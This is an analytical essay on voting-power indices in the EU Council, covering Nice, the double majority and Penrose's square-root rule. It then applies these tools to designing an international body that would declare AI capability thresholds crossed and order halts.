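Surprisingly, governments with more votes generally did worse, apart from Britain, though many of these differences are too small to be statistically significant.

The results don't fit the critics' predictions well either. Britain did better than the other large countries, including Germany, and no worse than Belgium or the Netherlands. Of the three small countries, only Luxembourg clearly fits the predictions. Garrett and Tsebelis wrote before Britain's change of government in 1997, so Britain may have become less isolated by the time of the interviews. That would support Felsenthal and Machover's argument that a constitution should not depend on governments' current positions.

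The ranking is weaker evidence against the indices than it looks. By Penrose's formula for success, a country with ten votes in the Council of fifteen should be on the winning side in 55.6 per cent of random votes and Finland in 51.8 per cent, a gap of less than four percentage points. Over 162 independent votes, chance alone would typically move the gap between two governments by five or six points. Even if the Penrose–Banzhaf measure were exactly right, a sample of this size might not show that large countries had any advantage.

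Golub's measure also makes governments that care about more issues look less successful. Suppose two governments are both 20 points from the outcome on every issue. If one rates the importance of every issue at 80 and the other at 20, their average losses are 1,600 and 400, although policy is equally close to what each wanted. Large countries take positions on more issues than small ones. A government that takes no position on an issue usually cares very little about it, so its loss will be small whatever happens.

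### What explains success

Golub tried to separate these influences with a regression. In the table, a positive number means a larger average loss. Network capital measures a government's diplomatic ties with other members and ranges from 0.54 to 3.72:

| Factor | All issues | Qualified majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position one point more extreme | +55 | +43 | +73 |
| One more point of network capital | −227 | −290 | no clear effect |
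| Holding the presidency | −462 | −425 | −431 |
| Taking a position on 1 per cent more of the issues | +33 | +47 | no clear effect |
| Being France | +546 | +735 | no clear effect |
| Being Germany | +339 | +368 | no clear effect |

Closeness to the centre has a large effect. Moving ten points away from it worsens a government's results about as much as being France does, and more than holding the presidency improves them. Closeness to the Commission or the Parliament has no clear effect, and neither does negotiating skill. The number of issues a government cares about also affects its results, but it doesn't fully explain those of France and Germany.

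The last two columns allow a more direct test of the indices. Every government has the same a priori power under unanimity, while under qualified majority voting France has about three times as much as Finland. France and Germany should therefore do relatively better under qualified majority voting, but Golub found that they did worse. Some of the difference may arise because the two rules apply to different subjects, but this result is harder to reconcile with the indices than the overall ranking.

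Other studies also find that votes have a limited effect. Bailer (2004), in *Bargaining Success in the European Union*, found that votes and economic strength helped governments only in certain policy areas. Lundgren and his colleagues found no clear winners in the reform of the eurozone, although Germany is commonly thought to have dominated the negotiations. Power resources made little difference. Governments did better if their positions were near the centre or close to the Commission's, especially when a proposal needed only a qualified majority.

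This fits the critics' model better than Golub's results do, because the Commission should matter most when it can choose which governments to win over. The two studies cover different kinds of decisions, so both could be right. *Everyone's a winner (almost)* (Cross 2013) considers another possible influence, the effort a government makes to put its position across during negotiations.

None of this shows how much power a government has, because a government can succeed by luck. The effect of extreme positions may mean only that governments near the centre tend to like the result, and the interviews did not record what would have happened if a government had wanted something else.

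### Adding observed preferences to an index

Other studies put observed preferences into an index, instead of studying success, and check how much the values change. Their results differ. Pajala and Widgrén's empirical indices were close to the ordinary Banzhaf index on average, whereas Kauppi and Widgrén explained much more of the budget once they allowed for governments that vote together.

The difference may come from the subject. A government's advantages and disadvantages may cancel out over many laws, but on the budget the same countries tend to pay in or receive money year after year. An index that ignores preferences is therefore more likely to mislead about money than about laws in general, even though the budget studies contain the strongest evidence that votes matter.

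## What happened when governments redesigned the Council's votes

Most enlargements forced the member governments to renegotiate the Council's voting rules, and every government had to agree to any new rule. Researchers applied power indices to the disputes over these rules in 1994, 2000 and 2003 to 2007. Negotiators made little use of this work, so the indices had few chances to mislead them. One can still ask whether a government would have learned more from an index or from the critics' kind of analysis.

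### Britain and the blocking minority

When the Council had twelve members, 23 of its 76 votes were enough to block a proposal, so Britain, Germany and Denmark could block one together. In 1994 Austria, Finland, Norway and Sweden were about to join, which would bring the total to 90 votes. Most governments wanted to raise the blocking minority to 27, but Britain wanted to keep it at 23. A critical account in the CVCE archive (2006) describes the fear that Britain meant to stop the Community from developing further, with the help of a few sceptical states.

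Johnston (1995), in *The Conflict over Qualified Majority Voting in the European Union*, used power indices to examine the British position. Garrett, McLean and Machover (1995), in their comment *Power, Power Indices and Blocking Power*, report his finding that, on both indices he used, Britain and the other three large states had more power with a blocking minority of 27 than with 23. By fighting for 23, Britain seemed to be trying to reduce its own power. Garrett and Machover soon took opposite sides in the dispute over indices.

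Norway's voters rejected membership, so the blocking minority became 26 of 87 votes. For that Council, one can compare the adopted rule with the British demand, treating all combinations of votes as equally likely:

| | 26 votes block (adopted) | 23 votes block (British demand) |
|---|---|---|
| A random proposal passes | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Britain is pivotal | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Britain's power to prevent action | 72.5% | 79.5% |
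| Britain's power to initiate action | 6.1% | 3.9% |

The British demand would have made Britain pivotal less often, because fewer proposals would have come close to passing, but it would have increased the share of successful proposals that Britain could have stopped. A government that mainly wants to avoid unwelcome laws should care more about the third row than the second. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure would therefore have misled the British government, while Coleman's measure of the power to prevent action would have supported its demand.

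The critics' spatial model leads to the same answer more directly. Suppose Britain is government 1 in the seven-member Council and policy starts at its ideal point. If five votes are needed, the Commission can move policy almost to 5. If six are needed, it has to satisfy government 2 and can move policy only to just short of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. An isolated government therefore gains from the stricter rule, even though its vote is less often decisive.

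Neither measure explains why Britain gave way. Major had told Parliament in December 1993 that all member states had to agree to any change in the voting rule (Hansard 1993), which seemed to give him a veto. But he also told the Commons that the government's first objective was for the enlargement negotiations to succeed. He said that without a treaty amendment, the blocking minority would rise automatically to 37 votes. Britain could therefore use its veto only by endangering an enlargement it supported, and the other governments knew this.

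Garrett, McLean and Machover recount that Major first insisted he would veto the increase and then had to back down, which led some MPs in his own party to call for his resignation. Foreign ministers meeting at Ioannina in Greece gave him a small concession, which European Voice, a newspaper on the Union's affairs, calls an honourable retreat. Under this concession, if at least 23 votes opposed a proposal but too few to block it, the Council would spend a "reasonable period" looking for a compromise.

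### The Treaty of Nice

In December 2000, governments met at Nice to prepare the Council for 27 members. They gave Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom 29 votes each, Spain and Poland 27 each, and the other states between 3 and 14, for a total of 345. To pass, a proposal would need at least 255 votes, cast by a majority of the states. Any government could also ask for a check that the supporters represented at least 62 per cent of the Union's population. Another passage in the treaty documents set the threshold at 258, and for a time it was unclear which figure was correct.

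In *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting*, Felsenthal and Machover (2001) were most worried about the threshold. They put the odds against a random proposal passing at about 12 to 1 in the Council of fifteen. Under the Nice rules for 27 members, the odds would be about 48 to 1 with a threshold of 255 votes and almost 60 to 1 with 258. As the Council grew, governments had usually kept the threshold at about 71 per cent of the votes, without realising that this made a majority harder to reach when members voted independently. At Nice they raised it to 74 per cent.

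The size of this effect depends on the assumption that governments vote independently. The effect is much smaller if governments are instead placed on a left–right line. A policy on that line is stuck if it lies between the government whose support is needed to move it left and the one whose support is needed to move it right. Under the 1995 rule, a majority could leave out at most 25 votes at either end, so governments with about 37 of the 87 votes, or 43 per cent, were in this middle stretch. Under Nice the figure was 165 of 345 votes, or 48 per cent. Both methods suggest that policy would become harder to change, but only the index suggests that it would become four times as hard.

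The Council kept passing laws under the Nice rules until 2014, so the worst fears proved wrong. The threshold may still have done harm if the Commission weakened its proposals to get them through.

Felsenthal and Machover also found the weights haphazard. Latvia and Luxembourg had four votes each, although Latvia had more than five times as many people. Hosli and Machover later cited Leech and Machover's calculation that a threshold above about 70 per cent of the Nice votes gave large states a noticeably smaller share of power than of votes. A reader could see Latvia's unequal treatment from the list of weights alone, but the threshold's effect appears only when one counts combinations of states, so a spatial analysis of a few likely bills would probably miss it.

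The population requirement shows the danger of relying on such counts. Felsenthal and Machover mention press reports that Germany wanted more power because reunification had made it much larger, while France wanted to keep the same number of votes as Germany. The population requirement seemed to satisfy both, but with the threshold at 255 votes, it changed the result in only 7 of the 134 million ways 27 governments could vote. Felsenthal and Machover concluded that it gave Germany no measurable advantage.

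In most of these seven cases, however, Germany and two of the other three largest states (Britain, France and Italy) were opposed to nearly everyone else. The population requirement allowed Germany and any two of those three to block a proposal by themselves, but the three could not do so without Germany. Three large governments are far more likely to act together than random voting implies, so Germany's advantage could matter. The index correctly showed that the cases were few, but their importance depends on governments' alliances, which it does not measure.

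### An objection from a negotiator

Axel Moberg, who took part in the negotiations for Sweden, argued in a 2002 account that the academics misunderstood what governments wanted. In his account, governments had stable interests and wanted to be able to defend them together with like-minded countries. That mainly meant being able to block proposals, and governments cared little about whether they were pivotal. He also saw hardly any risk of deadlock, because officials kept changing a proposal until enough governments could accept it.

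Hosli and Machover (2004), in *The Nice Treaty and Voting Rules in the Council*, conceded that blocking laws mattered more to politicians than passing them, and that most studies of the Council had paid too little attention to this. A minister who is outvoted by foreigners may lose votes at home, while failing to get a new law passed does less damage. The British dispute supports their view that blocking matters more.

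But they objected to Moberg's measure of blocking power, which compared a state's votes with the number needed to block. Suppose that three members have 4, 2 and 1 votes and a proposal needs 5, so any 3 votes can block it. Moberg's measure gives the member with 2 votes twice the blocking power of the member with 1. Yet swapping their numbers of votes would never change a result, so the two have the same power. Moberg was right about what governments wanted, but governments needed something like Coleman's measure to check whether they were getting it.

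On deadlock, Hosli and Machover replied that a high threshold has the disadvantage of making negotiations longer and harder, even if the final vote is a formality. Their argument is reasonable, but it does not support the particular odds they calculated.

Their account also shows how little influence the researchers had. Negotiators consulted no academic experts on voting rules, although economists had advised extensively on the internal market and the single currency. Before the summit, Felsenthal and Machover had made available a report comparing nine possible rules, but in their own words it "had no effect on the outcome". Index studies became more influential after the treaty was signed. Real Instituto Elcano's *Is the double majority really double* says these studies largely inspired the fear of paralysis in the public debate, where the French and German governments were among those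 criticising the rules they had helped to write.

### Penrose's square-root rule

Before Nice, Sweden proposed giving each state votes in proportion to the square root of its population. Penrose had given a theoretical basis for this rule in 1946, but the Swedish delegation described it as a convenient formula and denied that it had one.

His argument concerns the influence that citizens have through their governments. Suppose that a country has N voters and its minister votes in the Council as the majority at home wishes. A citizen decides the national result only if the others are evenly divided. If they vote independently with chance one half, an assumption that the evidence from real elections contradicts, the probability of this is

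(N − 1)! ÷ [((N − 1)/2)!]² ÷ 2^(N−1) ≈ √(2/(πN)).

This is about 1 in 1,250 for a country with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 for one with 100 million. Multiplying it by the country's chance of being pivotal in the Council gives

citizen's influence ≈ √(2/(πN)) × (country's Penrose–Banzhaf measure).

Citizens of all countries therefore have equal influence if each country's Penrose–Banzhaf measure is proportional to the square root of its population. Germany had about 204 times Malta's population in 2006, so equal influence would have required it to have about 14 times Malta's power. Under the Nice rules, it had about 8 times Malta's power.

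The rule concerns power, and weights proportional to the square roots do not automatically produce it. Two scholars at the Jagiellonian University in Cracow, Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, found a threshold that nearly does:

votes needed = ½ × (sum of the weights + √(sum of the squared weights)).

For the 27 members of 2007, this was about 61.6 per cent of the votes. Their proposal became known as the Jagiellonian Compromise.

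### Poland and the double majority

In 2003 a convention on the Union's future proposed to replace the weights with a double majority. A law would need the support of more than half of the states, representing at least 60 per cent of the population. Spain and Poland had nearly as many votes as Germany under Nice and stood to lose the most. The governments failed to reach an agreement in December, and in June 2004 they raised the requirements to 55 per cent of the states and 65 per cent of the population. That year a group of academics sent the governments an open letter supporting Penrose's rule.

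The constitutional treaty containing the double majority failed after French and Dutch voters rejected it. When the governments negotiated a replacement in 2007, Poland campaigned for the square root under the slogan "square root or death". Felsenthal and Machover (2007), in *Analysis of QM Rule Adopted by the Council of the European Union*, compared the Banzhaf indices under the three rules for the 27 members of the time, which included the United Kingdom but not Croatia:

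| | Nice | Double majority (55% and 65%) | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.8% | 11.6% | 9.4% |
| France | 7.8% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Spain | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Poland | 7.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Netherlands | 4.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Hungary | 3.7% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Latvia | 1.3% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Malta | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| A random proposal passes | 2.0% | 12.9% | 16.3% |

The double majority helps the largest and smallest states at the expense of those in between. The population requirement favours large states, and the requirement for a minimum number of states gives Malta the same weight as Germany. By Penrose's standard, a German citizen would have about 39 per cent more influence than a Polish one, and a Maltese citizen would have nearly twice as much as a German. Drafters can use an index to find this pattern, which is not obvious from the rule's wording. With a spatial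 model, they would have to average over many arrangements of governments to find it.

Poland's argument also served its interests, since the square root would have reduced its share of power by less than the double majority would. Although Poland's share would fall under the double majority, its Penrose–Banzhaf measure would roughly triple, from 0.031 under Nice to 0.098, because the Council could pass laws much more easily. Judged by this measure alone, Poland should have welcomed the new rule, but its power to prevent action would fall from 77 to 38 per cent. As with Britain in 1994, the government's position makes sense if it cared mostly about blocking.

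The summit of June 2007 kept the double majority but delayed it until November 2014 at the earliest and March 2017 at the latest.

### Why governments accept a voting rule

These disputes raise the question of why governments would give up a veto at all. Koenig and Braeuninger ask this about the 1980s, when the Council was already taking more decisions by qualified majority. They use a measure called inclusiveness, which is the share of winning coalitions that contain a given member. It follows from Coleman's measure:

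inclusiveness = (1 + power to prevent action) ÷ 2.

If all combinations of votes are equally likely, Poland would vote for 88 per cent of the proposals that pass under Nice and 69 per cent of those that pass under the double majority. Under unanimity the figure is 100 per cent for every government, but very little passes. A government has to weigh the laws it would gain from an easier rule against those it would have to accept against its will. Inclusiveness can describe this trade-off, but the choice depends on how much the government likes or dislikes the laws. So Garrett and Tsebelis were right that treaty negotiators need to predict policies.

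The outcome of a negotiation also depends on what happens if it fails. In a 2008 study of the negotiations that led to the Amsterdam Treaty, the political scientist Jonathan Slapin found that governments' ability to veto the treaty explained the results better than the power of large states did. This fits the two disputes over blocking. Poland could accept failure in 2007 because the Nice rules would have stayed in force, and it obtained a delay of several years. Britain, which could not easily accept failure in 1994, obtained little. Each government had one veto in both negotiations, so the Council's voting weights were irrelevant.

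### The present rule

The double majority has applied since 2014. With 27 members, 55 per cent means 15 states, and a blocking minority must include at least four. Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, calculated the Shapley–Shubik indices for the present members. Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018), in *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit*, calculated the Banzhaf indices for the same 27 states from somewhat older population figures, both for the present rule and for the square-root rule:

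| | Share of population | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf index | Banzhaf index under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.6% | 17.9% | 11.9% | 9.9% |
| France | 15.2% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Poland | 8.4% | 6.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Belgium | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Denmark | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Malta | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

Whether Germany has too much power depends on the standard. By Penrose's rule it has about a fifth too much. Petróczy and Csató instead compare the Shapley–Shubik index with population, because people in the same country tend to have similar views, and on that basis Germany has slightly too little. The judgments about Poland and Malta are safer, because Poland has less than its fair share by either standard and Malta has more.

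Like the population requirement at Nice, the requirement that four states oppose a proposal is politically significant but looks trivial in a count of coalitions. It rules out only 21 of more than 67 million blocking coalitions, and researchers usually ignore it. But without it, Germany, France and Italy could block a proposal on their own, because together they have 47 per cent of the population.

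Indices have been more helpful in finding the side effects of other changes. Kirsch and colleagues found that when Britain left, Poland's Banzhaf index rose by 29 per cent, while the indices of the eight smallest states fell, even though one fewer state shared the power. This happened mainly because the requirement for 55 per cent of members dropped from 16 states to 15, which made small states less necessary. If the requirement had stayed at 16, all the small states would have gained. Studying governments' positions would probably not have revealed this.

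In September 2023, a Franco-German working group on reforming the Union recommended changing both requirements to 60 per cent. According to Petróczy and Csató, the group had not examined the consequences for voting power. The new rule would require 17 states instead of 15, which would shift power to small countries and reduce the share of combinations of states that can pass a proposal from 13.2 to 8.4 per cent. Requiring 14 states and 61 per cent of the population would raise that share to 20.8 per cent without reducing any state's Shapley–Shubik index by more than 2 per cent.

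The shift towards small countries is a useful warning. The forecast of more deadlock is less reliable because it treats all combinations of votes as equally likely. Petróczy and Csató themselves prefer the Shapley–Shubik index because they argue that governments tend to support the same bills. If so, the chance of passing a bill depends mostly on the stricter of the two requirements. The stricter requirement is now 65 per cent of the population and would become 17 of 27 states, or 63 per cent, so the reform might make little difference to how often the Council can act.

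## Applying the dispute to a body that declares AI thresholds crossed

The founders of a threshold body would have to settle the questions that divided governments at Nice, such as how many votes each state gets and how many votes a decision requires. They would also have to decide who may put a finding to a vote, and whether AI development continues while the members disagree.

No international body yet has the authority to declare AI thresholds crossed. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* gives governments shared evidence about opportunities and risks, but governments decide how to respond. The UN presented it just before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026.

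### Existing and proposed procedures

The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It imposes extra duties, such as risk assessments, incident reports and cybersecurity measures, on companies whose general-purpose AI models present "systemic risk" (*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

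Recent proposals go further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a global halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose letting national AI safety institutes have dangerous models paused.

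The third proposal comes from the research organisation Forethought. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a group of countries that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together and ban large training runs outside the project. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project is modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

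Most of these procedures use the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Procedure | Who may start it | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: alert about a model | Members of a scientific panel | A majority of the panel, then the Commission | The alert has no effect |
| AI Act: model trained with over 10^25 FLOP | The company must notify the Commission | No vote, but the company may argue for an exception | The model counts as a systemic risk |
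| US–China draft: training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The government concerned reports it | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve | The run cannot start |
| US–China draft: pause of a run | A technical body | The technical body, but either country may veto | The run continues |
| US–China draft: urgent change to a threshold | The head of the technical body | The head for 30 days, then both countries | The change lapses |
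| Safety institutes' treaty: pause of a model | The institutes | The institutes, with no stated voting rule | Unclear |
| Intelsat-style project: training run over 10^27 FLOP | The developer | A majority of votes, weighted by investment | The run cannot start |
| Intelsat-style project: finding that AGI exists | Not stated | A committee of experts, with no stated voting rule | The first treaty can last until 2045 |

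The AI Act's panel has the most detailed voting rule. The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of AI models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members, 31 of the 60, to support any alert. If the experts voted by tossing coins, each would be pivotal about 10 per cent of the time.

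But Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" act on an alert, and Article 52 allows it to classify a model without one. The Commission's choice determines the result whatever the experts do, so the panel has no voting power over the classification, just as Luxembourg had none in the Council of 1958. The member states have none either, because the Commission only has to inform the board on which they sit. A well-reasoned alert from 31 experts might still be hard to ignore, but a voting-power index does not measure persuasion.

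Even for the alert itself, the number 31 can mislead, because the rule requires a majority of all members and an absent expert therefore counts as a no. If only 40 take part, 31 of them, more than three-quarters, have to agree. The panel may also adopt rules for voting by silence, in which members who do not object usually count as agreeing. Under such rules, the 20 absent experts could help an alert pass instead of preventing it.

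The voting weights in the Intelsat-style project are more misleading. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone. Its Banzhaf index for those decisions would be 1, and every other member's would be 0. Forethought intends other countries to have influence over only a few major decisions, which require two-thirds of the votes.

This protection is weaker than it looks. Votes depend on equity, but companies can buy equity without getting votes. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent on offer, and only equity with voting rights counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to take major decisions alone. The plan's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that requirement. The list of major decisions does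 not include choosing the experts who decide whether AGI exists, so the United States could presumably choose them alone.

### A secretariat that controls what reaches the vote

The proposals leave too much open for a full comparison, so this section uses a simpler, hypothetical threshold body. Like the critics' model of the Council, it has seven states with one vote each and needs five votes to pass a declaration. If each state votes by coin toss, a declaration passes in 29 of 128 cases, and each state is pivotal with probability 15/64.

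Now suppose that only a technical secretariat may table a finding. The secretariat becomes an eighth player, and no declaration can pass without it. It is pivotal whenever at least five states would vote yes, which has probability 29/128. A state is pivotal only if the secretariat tables the finding, with probability 1/2, and exactly four of the other six states vote yes. Each state's Penrose–Banzhaf measure therefore falls from 15/64 to 15/128, and the chance of a declaration halves to 29/256.

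One can also calculate what happens if states have a way around the secretariat:

| Who may table a finding | Secretariat is pivotal | Each state is pivotal | A declaration passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat alone | 22.7% | 11.7% | 11.3% |
| Secretariat, or six states together | 16.4% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Secretariat, or any one state | 0% | 23.4% | 22.7% |

In the second row, a declaration needs either the secretariat and five states or six states without it. This is equivalent to a body of eight equal members that needs six votes, so the secretariat has the same power as a state. In the third row, the secretariat's consent never matters, because any five states that would vote for a finding include one that can table it. Allowing any three states to table a finding jointly would have the same effect and make it harder for a single state to waste the body's time.

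An index can therefore account for gatekeeping, and Coleman's two measures separate its effect on blocking a declaration from its effect on initiating one. A state's power to prevent a declaration is 52 per cent with or without the secretariat, because the secretariat cannot force a finding through. A state's power to initiate one falls from 15/99 to 15/227, or from 15 to 7 per cent, with the secretariat as gatekeeper. Gatekeeping thus more than halves the power of states that want a declaration to bring one about, without weakening reluctant states.

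The size of these effects depends on treating the secretariat's decision as another coin toss. A real secretariat would be more likely to submit a finding when the evidence was strong, and the states would then be more likely to support it. The choice of index also matters, because the secretariat has about twice as much power as a state on the Penrose–Banzhaf measure but about four times as much on the Shapley–Shubik index (3/8 against 5/56). It's still safe to conclude that the secretariat has a veto in the first row and no voting power in the third.

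### States that judge the same evidence

Suppose the states all want to stop dangerous systems but differ in how sure they need to be. State 1 will vote for a declaration if it thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance that a system is dangerous. The others need 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent, and all seven see the same evidence.

The body will then make a declaration only if the evidence points to a chance of at least 60 per cent. State 5, the fifth most willing, alone sets this minimum. No decision would change if state 4 raised its standard to 50 per cent or state 7 lowered its to 85 per cent. But if state 5 raised its standard to 70 per cent, the body would stop acting when the evidence pointed to a chance between 60 and 70 per cent. Yet any index that leaves out preferences gives all seven states the same power.

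This model also shows more concretely how a different majority rule would change the body's decisions. If four votes were enough, the body would act on a 40 per cent chance of danger. If it needed six, it would wait for an 80 per cent chance, and if it needed unanimity, 95 per cent. These percentages are invented, but a drafter may find figures like these easier to use than a change in a member's probability of being pivotal.

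The secretariat also has either full power or none here, which its index value of 29/128 does not reflect. If it tables a finding when it sees a 50 per cent chance of danger, its right to table makes no difference, because the states will reject anything below 60 per cent. If it waits for a 75 per cent chance, that becomes the body's standard.

Someone who does not know which state will be fifth can give each a probability of 1/7, which is again the Shapley–Shubik index. But founders would have some idea, because states with leading AI developers have the most to lose from a halt and would probably demand the most evidence. If two of the seven states have leading developers, they will be sixth and seventh, and the body can act without either. If three do, the least reluctant of them is fifth and sets the standard of evidence for the whole body. A change in which states have leading developers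 can therefore change who controls the body, while every state's index stays the same.

### A secretariat that also proposes the terms

So far the secretariat has decided only whether the states vote. Its power grows if it can also propose how strict the halt will be. Suppose 0 means no restrictions and higher numbers mean stricter ones. The states' ideal points are 1 to 7, the secretariat's is 10, and the states can only accept or reject its proposal.

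As in the critics' model of the consultation procedure, state 3 is pivotal. It accepts anything below 2 × 3 − 0 = 6, so the secretariat gets just under 6. If the secretariat's ideal point were 1, it would propose 1 and get it, because every state prefers 1 to 0. The same states, with the same votes, could therefore end up with very light or rather strict restrictions, depending on who runs the secretariat.

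This advantage shrinks if any five states may amend the proposal. Five states want stricter terms whenever the proposal is below 3, and five want looser terms whenever it is above 5. Only results from 3 to 5 are stable, so a strict secretariat can get no more than 5.

A lenient secretariat with an ideal point of 1 creates a different problem. It prefers no restrictions, one step away, to a result of 3 or more, at least two steps away, so it will table nothing. Giving states the right to amend could therefore prevent any halt unless they can also table a finding themselves. A drafter who considered only one of these rights would miss this problem.

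Founders could avoid bargaining over terms by fixing the consequences of a finding in the treaty. The states would then vote yes or no, the kind of decision that indices describe best. But the choice of consequences would still affect the votes, and stricter terms can lead to fewer restrictions. States 3 to 7 would support terms of 4, but only states 4 to 7 would support terms of 7, so a declaration with the stricter terms would fail even if all seven states agreed that the system was dangerous.

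In all these cases, the secretariat's Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 29/128 as long as only the secretariat may table a finding. The index reflects the secretariat's power to prevent a vote, but not what it can get in exchange for allowing one.

### What happens without a decision

Under the rule of five votes out of seven, any three states can block a decision, so the rule's effect depends on what happens when there aren't five votes. If development continues until five states vote for a halt, three states can prevent the halt. If the treaty stops development automatically and five states must vote to lift the halt, three states can keep it in place.

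Each state is pivotal with probability 15/64 whether the vote is to impose a halt or to lift one, so the index is the same in both cases. But if the states toss coins, there is a halt 23 per cent of the time when the vote is to impose it and 77 per cent of the time when the vote is to lift it.

The two arrangements give different results when three or four states want a halt, because neither side then has five votes. The table shows how often this happens for different majorities. In the second column the states vote independently, and in the third they share the same unknown probability of favouring a halt:

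| Votes needed, of 7 | Default decides, independent votes | Default decides, shared probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 54.7% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 98.4% | 75.0% |

Under a simple majority the default does not matter, because one side always has four votes. The more votes a decision requires, the more often neither side has enough and the outcome is the default the founders chose. This is true under either assumption about how states vote.

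Scher and colleagues use both kinds of default in their draft. A training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors, so either country can block it. If monitoring later reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body may order a pause, but either country can veto the order. The two countries have equal power in both decisions, but the more cautious one gets its way before the run starts and the less cautious one does afterwards.

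The draft also allows the head of the technical body to tighten a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. This lets the body act quickly without giving an official lasting power over governments. A treaty with this rule should specify whether the head may reissue the same change once it lapses.

Scholefield and colleagues are less clear. They write that the safety institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that development has to wait for their approval. But they then write that states should pause a model if the institutes find its risk unacceptable, which suggests that development may continue until they do. If the institutes disagree among themselves, the first statement implies a pause and the second does not.

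This is partly a question of who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues attribute to Righetti the view that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it. Miotti and Wasil, who also drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), think developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. A voting-power index can't settle this disagreement, but the table suggests that who bears the burden of proof matters more than the choice between five votes and six.

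The AI Act assigns the burden of proof according to training compute. *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the company has to argue otherwise. Below that level, the Commission has to show that a model has comparable capabilities or impact. After such a designation, the company must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

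The Intelsat-style project has a less obvious default. A finding that AGI exists starts a five-year deadline for replacing the first treaty. Without such a finding, the first treaty can last until 2045. The United States would have most of the votes under that treaty and could probably choose the experts who make the finding. It might therefore be able to delay a renegotiation without using a formal veto.

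### How a finding differs from a European law

Indices suit a threshold body better than they suit the Council in some ways. If the treaty fixes the consequences, states vote yes or no on a single question, and nobody can offer a compromise. There is also no voting record from which to estimate states' positions, so a spatial model would rely on guesses, whereas researchers studying the Council could interview officials and read minutes.

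Whether a threshold has been crossed is also partly a question of fact. States may vote differently because they interpret the evidence differently rather than because they want different policies. This makes it harder to predict who will vote with whom, which is closer to what defenders of indices assume. But it also makes coin tosses a poor model, since strong evidence should move all the votes in the same direction.

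A better model would include whether the system is really dangerous. Suppose that each state judges this correctly 80 per cent of the time, votes according to its judgment, and makes its mistakes independently of the others:

| States that must favour a halt | A dangerous system escapes | A safe system is halted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 0.5% |

The first row also describes a body that halts development automatically and needs five votes to lift the halt, because three states can then keep it in place. Reversing the default swaps the two error rates. Founders who think missing a dangerous system is much worse than an unnecessary halt should therefore prefer the automatic halt. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure cannot guide this choice, because it does not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

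The low error rates depend on the states erring independently. If all seven rely on the secretariat's evaluation and it is right 80 per cent of the time, the body will be wrong 20 per cent of the time whatever majority it needs. Such shared reliance is a realistic danger. Scholefield and colleagues note that a safety institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Other institutes would have to accept its results, which would give the developer's home country influence that does not appear in the voting rule.

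The facts are also hard to establish. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. According to Righetti, a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer biology questions correctly without being able to help a beginner make a biological weapon. States could disagree in good faith about such a result, and a state that wanted to avoid a halt could easily give a credible reason for voting no.

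Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on capabilities, but they use computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Inspectors can estimate computation without asking states to vote. But a limit on computation becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three every year. After two years, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could be as capable as one that would have taken 9 × 10^24 before. Someone would still have to vote on new limits, so a threshold based on computation mostly postpones the problem of voting power.

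Other features of a threshold body favour the critics. The Council votes on many different subjects, but a threshold body would answer nearly the same question each time. A state with a leading AI company would have a similar reason to oppose a halt in every vote, so its advantages and disadvantages would not cancel out across votes. The body might also only ever make a few declarations, in which case long-run averages would be of little use.

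One can see how much this matters by assuming that some states will always vote against a halt while the rest toss coins:

| States certain to oppose a halt | Halt, if five must vote to impose it | Halt, if five must vote to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 65.6% |
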